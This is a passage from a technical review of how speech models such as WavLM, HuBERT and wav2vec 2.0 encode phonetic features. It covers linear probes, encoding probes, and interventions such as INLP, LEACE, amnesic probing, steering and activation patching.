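About two thirds of the analogies in the second column include a phone that English lacks, which makes WavLM's 93% impressive. The results for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are less impressive, because the MFCCs from clips beat wav2vec 2.0 in both columns and HuBERT in the second. Choi and colleagues suspect that the clips help because each one has its volume normalised separately. They also note that the similarities between MFCC vectors are all close to 1, so the MFCCs' successes depend on small differences.

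The test is fairly lenient. [p] and [d] already resemble [b] more than most phones do, so their combination could pass even if the two voicing steps weren't quite parallel. A stricter test in the same study checked whether steps for the same feature resembled each other more than mismatched steps did. The speech models again did better than MFCCs and spectrograms, so shared directions show up under both tests. The best layers in the stricter test were usually in the middle of the network, whereas WavLM and HuBERT had peaked at the final layer in the first test.

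To see whether the length of a step matters as well as its direction, Choi and colleagues built a voicing vector v by subtracting the average activation of all voiceless consonants from that of all voiced ones. They added a multiple of it to every frame of a chosen phone in WavLM's final layer:

new activation = h + λv

They had trained a vocoder, a network that generates audio, to turn WavLM's activations back into sound. Running it on the altered activations let them measure the resulting audio with ordinary acoustic tools. They did this for eight features and 3,000 utterances from held-out recordings, with λ drawn at random between −5 and 5.

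All eight acoustic measures changed gradually in the direction that phonetics predicts. Raising λ for the voicing of a [b] made voicing start earlier, and at high values the voicing extended into the closure. Negative λ made voicing start later. Adding the rounding vector to the [i] of *peak* lowered its resonances as rounded lips would, although English has no rounded [i]. The effect levelled off in some cases, for example when the researchers added voicing to consonants that were already voiced.

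These results tell us much more than a probe score does, because they show that the same direction applies to many consonants and that distance along it has a phonetic meaning. However, they depend on a single vocoder, which may smooth over irregularities in the activations, and they don't show whether WavLM itself uses the direction.

The title's example of [d] − [t] also simplifies the method. A vector from a single pair of phones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the vector from all consonants, probably because the two phones in a pair often differ in more than one feature. More data from the same pair doesn't bring it much closer, but 256 random examples each of voiced and voiceless consonants gave almost the same vector as all consonants. Even when computed from all consonants, the vectors for voicing, nasality and sonority (the open, resonant quality of sounds such as [m]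 and [l]) point in similar directions, because nasals are always sonorant and sonorants are almost always voiced. The voicing vector is therefore partly a sonority vector. Using only plosives and fricatives would reduce this overlap.

### A phone recogniser without a trained classifier

If phones are combinations of shared directions, it should be possible to recognise a phone that never occurred in the training labels. An ordinary linear probe can't do this, because it has no weights for such a phone. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, from July 2026, describes a recogniser that can. For each PanPhon feature, it computes a direction by subtracting the average activation of phones without the feature from that of phones with it. It then projects each frame onto these directions to score it for voicing, nasality and so on, and picks the phone whose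 listed features best match the scores.

The researchers computed the directions from TIMIT and tested them on the corpus of 95 other languages. Their error measure gives partial credit when the predicted phone shares features with the correct one, so the percentage of phones predicted incorrectly may be higher than the error. Given the true phone boundaries, the error was 6.4 for phones that occur in TIMIT and 9.4 for phones that don't. The small difference is good evidence that the directions carry over to new combinations of features.

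Reducing the labelled training set from 4,620 utterances to 18, less than a minute of audio, hardly changed the results. This fits the finding that a few hundred examples are enough to determine a phonological vector.

The method is much worse at recognising English phones than a network trained in full. When it had to find the phone boundaries itself, its error on TIMIT was 22.9, compared with 7.2 and 8.7 for two versions of WavLM fine-tuned on the same corpus. Its average error on three multilingual test sets was 28.9, between the two WavLM models' 22.0 and 34.2. About half of its TIMIT error came from misplaced boundaries. The rest arose either because a phone's position is only roughly the sum of its features or because the average differences are not the best directions for telling phones apart. A trained linear probe can adjust its weights to avoid directions in which phones vary a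 lot for other reasons, but a difference of averages does not account for that variation.

### Voicing, duration and pitch

A probe may predict a label from a property that merely tends to accompany it, and the overlap between voicing and sonority is one example of this problem. In English, /b/ usually has a shorter closure than /p/ between vowels, and the vowel after it tends to start at a lower pitch. A voicing probe could therefore score well on a layer that encodes duration and pitch but has no direction for voicing itself. The score would still be a correct measure of usable information, but it would be misleading to say that the layer represents voicing.

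One check is to train one probe on duration and pitch alone, and another on duration, pitch and the activation. The second probe's improvement over the first shows what the activation adds, which is the idea behind the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues. Another check is to test the probe on examples where the cues conflict, such as a /b/ with an unusually long closure.

*Beyond Decodability* proposes an encoding probe, which predicts activations from labels and other known features, rather than labels from activations. The study used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For each frame, the inputs were 25 acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness, the probability of each phone according to a separate recogniser, and the speaker's identity. The researchers measured the share of the variance in the activations that the regression left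 unexplained. They then removed one group of features, fitted the regression again and recorded how much the unexplained share rose.

The method addresses a question that ordinary probes leave open. In the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0, linear probes identified the speaker with up to 94.5% accuracy and the phone with up to 70.3%, averaged over classes so that rare ones count equally. These maxima come from different layers:

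| Layer | Speaker, % | Phone, % |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.4 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| 9 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| 10 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| 12 | 94.5 | 46.3 |

At layer 12, the speaker is twice as easy to identify as the phone, but the two scores have no common scale, so they do not show whether the speaker's voice or the phones shape that layer more. A small, consistent shift for each speaker is enough for high speaker accuracy, even if phones move the activations much further.

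The encoding probe gave the opposite result. At every layer, removing either the acoustic measurements or the phone probabilities left more variance unexplained than removing the speaker's identity did. In a version of the model fine-tuned to transcribe speech, the speaker's identity contributed even less. In that version's upper layers, phones contributed more than in the original model, and acoustics contributed less.

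In a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, removing acoustic or phonetic features made almost no difference to the variance explained from about layer 7 upwards, whereas removing the speaker's identity left nearly all the variance unexplained. An ordinary linear probe could still identify phones from the top layers at well above the baseline, so a phone score can come from a tiny part of the variation in a layer.

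Comparisons between kinds of features need some caution, because a group with more numbers can explain more variance. When the researchers compressed their 100-number description of each word to 25 numbers, its contribution fell to 57% of the original. They therefore rely more on comparing the same features across models, as with the fine-tuned versions. Speaker identity is constant throughout a recording, so it can't explain variation from one frame to the next, where phones have most of their effect. Since the regression is linear, it may miss features that the model encodes nonlinearly.

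The encoding probe can also show when two features are too closely related to tell apart. In a hypothetical example, a regression on voicing, duration and other features leaves 60% of the variance unexplained.

| Features removed | Variance unexplained, % | Increase, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | |
| Voicing | 61 | 1 |
| Duration | 61 | 1 |
| Voicing and duration | 70 | 10 |

Removing voicing or duration alone hardly matters, because the other feature provides most of the same information. Together they account for 10 points, but 8 of those could belong to either, and no regression on these recordings can divide them. The researcher would need recordings where the two features vary more independently, such as speech at several speeds.

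## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A linear probe can recover voicing from a layer even if nothing later in the model depends on voicing. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe after the speech model and on a different task, so a high score shows that the activations correlate with the labels, but not that this correlation affects the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the activations and run the rest of the model.

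### Two small networks

Two invented networks show how a probe score can mislead in either direction. Each has a layer with two coordinates, x₁ for voicing and x₂ for place, which take the values +1 or −1 as in the earlier example with [b], [d], [p] and [t].

The first network only has to distinguish lip sounds from the others, and its output is 5x₂. A linear probe reads voicing from x₁ with 100% accuracy. But setting x₁ to zero in every frame does not change the network's output, because x₁ has no weight in it.

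The second network has to compute the product x₁x₂. Its next layer has two units, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and its output is a + b − 1. The output is +1 when the two coordinates match and −1 when they differ, so it always equals the product. A linear probe on x₁ and x₂ extracts 0 bits about the product, even though the network's output depends only on the product.

Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which models were trained on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help them with their task. Probes could sometimes predict the property anyway.

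*Heard but Not Heeded* reports a similar mismatch in speech. In the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio, linear probes identified the speaking style with 78% to 80% accuracy throughout the decoder, the part that produces the answers. When the researchers asked the model to describe the tone, it gave the right style for only 19.7% of recordings, against 14.3% by chance. They had to sort its free-form answers into seven styles, and may have marked some correct answers wrong. Changing the style information inside the decoder would test more directly whether the answers depend on it.

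### Removing one direction

The simplest intervention removes the direction that a probe has found. If w holds a linear probe's weights for [p] minus its weights for [b], the edited activation is

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

This makes w·h′ zero, so the probe gives the same odds of [p] against [b] for every frame. The researcher passes h′ to the next layer and measures how much worse the model's output gets.

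In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that projecting out the direction a probe uses doesn't test whether the model needs the information. Suppose a layer stores a label y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. The projection leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second coordinate. The model's output collapses if the next layer uses the first coordinate and stays the same if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y is still available in both cases.

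Jiang found the same problem in small sequence models. One task was parity, tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After Jiang removed one probe direction and trained a new probe, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 trained networks. In a task that required counting nested brackets, removing one direction reduced a model's accuracy by nearly a third, even though a new probe did as well as the original.

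For a label with two values, though, removing one direction can be enough if it is the right direction. In Jiang's example with y equal to +1 or −1, the average activations of the two classes are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Removing the direction between these averages turns every activation into (0, 0), so a new probe cannot distinguish the classes. More generally, projecting out the difference between two class averages makes the averages equal. No linear probe can then beat a constant guess on cross-entropy, by the same theorem that explained why standardising utterances defeats linear speaker probes. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the activations are centred and vary equally in all directions, this projection is also the smallest edit that works. A test of [p] against [b] should therefore remove the direction between their average activations rather than the direction given by the probe's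 weights.

### Removing all linearly readable information

With many phones, one direction is not enough. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe with weight matrix W.
2. Replace every activation h with (I − W⁺W)h, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. The product of W and the new activation is always zero.
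3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until no linear probe beats the majority guess.

Each round can remove as many directions as there are classes. With 38 phones, twenty rounds could remove 760 of the 768 dimensions in a HuBERT Base layer, leaving only eight for the next layer to use.

*LEACE* avoids the repetition. It proves that the theorem about class averages also holds in reverse, so a linear probe can beat a constant guess whenever the averages differ, and it gives a formula that equalises them in one step:

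h′ = h − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^−½ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the directions along which the class averages differ, and Σ^½ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from h makes the class averages equal. The LEACE formula makes the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, of any affine map that does this.

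LEACE removes at most one dimension fewer than the number of classes, because the differences between the class averages and the overall mean span no more dimensions than that. For 38 phones, the limit is 37. In BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions for 18 part-of-speech tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

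### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed each property from BERT's final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time.

| Property removed | Linear probe before removal, % | Directions removed | Words correct after removal, % | Words correct after random removal, % |
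|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe on BERT found the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label, but removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. In these runs, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, removing the phrase-start information lowered prediction accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The information may have mattered more in earlier layers, because removing it from some middle layers hurt prediction more.

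The first row is much weaker evidence, because removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT still predicted correctly. Each random control removes as many directions as the method to its left.

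| Property removed | INLP | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than its random control, so it gives no evidence that BERT uses those two. LEACE did more damage than its control for all three, but its effects were much smaller than INLP's. Removing the 45 part-of-speech tags lowered performance by 23 points with LEACE and almost 80 with INLP, so most of INLP's effect comes from the other information it removes. A simpler method, which projects out one direction per class based on the class averages, also did more damage than its control for all three properties.

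### Checking what the edit removed

Random directions are an imperfect control because they usually carry only an average share of the variance. Directions that separate phones may carry much more, and removing them could do more damage for that reason alone. Jiang added a control that removed random directions whose variance was within 20% of that along the probe's direction. Removing these did almost no damage, so where removing the probe's direction did damage, the amount of variance couldn't explain it. The same control would be useful for phones.

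A probe trained on standardised activations needs one more check, because its direction may lie mostly along coordinates the model hardly uses. To apply the direction to the original activations, the researcher divides each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation, which gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary. Jiang found that removing such a direction from one model had almost no effect for this reason.

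Training a new probe after the edit shows whether the information is gone. The researcher needs to test this probe on speakers whose recordings weren't used to calculate the edit, because LEACE equalises the class averages only on the data it was fitted to. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compared five ways of finding the phone and speaker subspaces of activations. LEACE did best overall, but it still left substantial information behind on unseen data.

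Cross-entropy is a better measure of the new probe than AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores above a random member of the other. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal class averages don't guarantee chance AUROC. For example, if three quarters of the [p] frames score 1, the rest score −3, and every [b] frame scores 0, both averages are zero, but a random [p] still outscores a random [b] 75% of the time.

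Elazar and colleagues also tested whether giving BERT the correct labels would restore its accuracy. They attached a learned vector for the correct label to each edited activation and retrained the output layer. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, word accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, but with grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, which suggests that INLP had also removed other information. Full recovery is only moderate evidence that an edit removed nothing but the label information, because adding the labels to unedited activations also raised accuracy, by 3 to 4 points.

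Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The layers after the edit had converted information that linear probes couldn't detect into a linear form.

*LEACE* deals with this by erasing the label at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that already reflect the earlier ones. In Pythia-12B, a text model, erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, while random erasure raised it only to 0.63. The larger increase is weaker evidence that the model uses parts of speech than its size suggests, because part of it probably came from activations unlike any produced in training. Predicting words from their overall frequency alone would give a loss of 2.66, so the edited model did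 worse than one that ignores context.

A label may be easiest to read at one layer while removing it matters most at another. When LEACE was applied to one layer of BERT at a time, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes do best at earlier layers. A peak in phone probe accuracy across HuBERT's layers therefore doesn't show which layer's phonetic information matters most for its predictions.

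### What linear erasure leaves behind

Even a perfect linear edit can leave the label fully readable to an MLP. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender associations from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. *LEACE* has the same limitation, and the paper conjectures that no practical method can hide a label from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

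In the second invented network, the two classes have the same average, (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing and the network stays 100% accurate. A researcher who looked only at the output might conclude that the network doesn't use x₁x₂, even though that is the only thing it computes.

One of Jiang's parity models behaved much like this. After 23 directions were removed, a new linear probe was right 51.4% of the time (chance was 50%), but the model still solved the task perfectly well. It must have relied on something that linear probes couldn't read at that layer. In most of the other parity models, removing the probe directions eliminated more than half of the accuracy above chance, whereas removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. However, many of the probe-direction erasures reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

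If removing a label in an amnesic test hurts performance much more than the random controls do, the model probably depends on the directions removed. But if removing it doesn't hurt performance, the model may still use the label in a nonlinear form. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 could well do this, since every Transformer layer contains an MLP. Training an MLP probe on the edited activations shows whether the label is still available to such a layer.

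### Interventions inside speech models

Besides removing information, researchers can intervene by steering, which adds a direction to the activations, or by activation patching, which replaces activations from one recording with those from another. Both test whether a change can alter the output, while removal tests whether the model needs the information.

Researchers have applied all three to speech models:

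- *Beyond Transcription* (2025) replaces or zeroes the outputs of individual components in the speech recogniser Whisper and in Qwen2-Audio.
- *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) adds a vector to Whisper's encoder to stop it from transcribing words in recordings that contain no speech.
- *Represented but Ignored* (2026) patches activations in audio-language models to study prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech.

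Swapping in both directions is a useful control for patching. In one model, patching layer 26 at the position where the answer begins changed the output in opposite directions for opposite swaps, as expected if the patch carries the prosodic information. Patching layer 1 there had almost no effect. Patching every position could also change the output, but not consistently in the expected direction. A change in output is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the prosodic information unless the change is in the expected direction.

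*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) comes closest to the design that a phone test needs, because it edits a recogniser's encoder and then scores the transcript. It studies a direction that corresponds to a transcription habit, which the paper links to tuning for benchmarks. Projecting this direction out made the habit 82% to 92% less frequent in three recognisers. Adding it while the recognisers processed ordinary recordings had a weaker effect, raising the habit's rate from 1% or 2% to between 5% and 11%.

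A brief literature search found no experiment that changes a phone direction inside an audio recogniser and measures the effect on the transcript, or that changes one inside HuBERT and measures the effect on the masked prediction. The voicing edits by Choi and colleagues tested how a vocoder trained on WavLM's activations responds, not how WavLM itself responds. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) steers a speech generator and tests the model's own output, but a generator may use its activations differently from a recogniser.

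Two experiments without audio come closer to testing whether a model uses phone information. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* moved activations in the late layers of text models along a single phonological direction. At best, this reversed 84% to 90% of the choices between *a* and *an*, depending on the model. These models can therefore use a linear phonological direction, at least to choose between two words.

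Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied a small recurrent network that receives a word as a list of phoneme symbols and repeats it. They edited its internal state z to replace one phoneme with another:

z′ = z + φ(p) ⊙ (x_new − x_old)

The vectors x stand for the two phonemes, and φ(p) scales and rotates the difference between them according to its position p in the word. In the simpler versions, φ(p) only scales the difference, and ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. For example, the edit should replace the /n/ in *ant* with /s/. The network produced exactly the intended sequence for 72.3% of edits from real words to invented ones, and for 92.7% of edits from invented words to real ones.

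These results show that phoneme edits can control a network's output very precisely, but not that edits along a probe's direction would, because Momeni and colleagues trained φ, and in their best version also the phoneme vectors, to make the network produce the right output. They also tested only one trained network.

In the network they described, a phoneme changed the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions in a word, but in nearly unrelated directions at distant ones. An edit that rotated with position succeeded on 72.3% of the invented words, compared with 63.1% for an edit that only changed in size. If a speech model had a similar code, a phone probe with one average direction for [p] would fit some positions much better than others.

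### A test for phone directions

The missing experiment on a speech recogniser would be fairly simple. The researcher records many speakers saying pairs such as *peak* and *beak* in sentences that suit either word, so that the recogniser can't guess the word from context. Using recordings of other speakers, the researcher then computes a direction at one layer by subtracting the average activation of [pʰ] frames from that of [b] frames.

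For steering, the researcher adds a multiple of this direction to the consonant's frames in *peak* and counts how many transcripts change to *beak* with no other errors. The researcher then subtracts it from *beak* to test the reverse change, and repeats both tests with random directions of the same variance to measure how many changes any edit of that size would cause. For removal, the researcher projects the direction out of both words, uses new linear and MLP probes to check that the distinction is gone, and counts confusions between *p* and *b*. Errors on unrelated sounds such as [m] and [s] show how much general damage the edit does.

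HuBERT produces no transcript, but it was trained to predict the clusters of masked frames. A researcher could edit the visible frames of a consonant, mask some of its other frames, and test whether the predicted clusters shift towards those typical of [b].

Editing only the consonant's frames may not be enough in either model, because activations at neighbouring frames also contain information about the consonant. If removal causes no errors, the researcher should repeat it on the frames just before and after the consonant. If steering turns *peak* into *beak* but removal still has no effect, the model can respond to the direction but has other evidence of which consonant the speaker produced.
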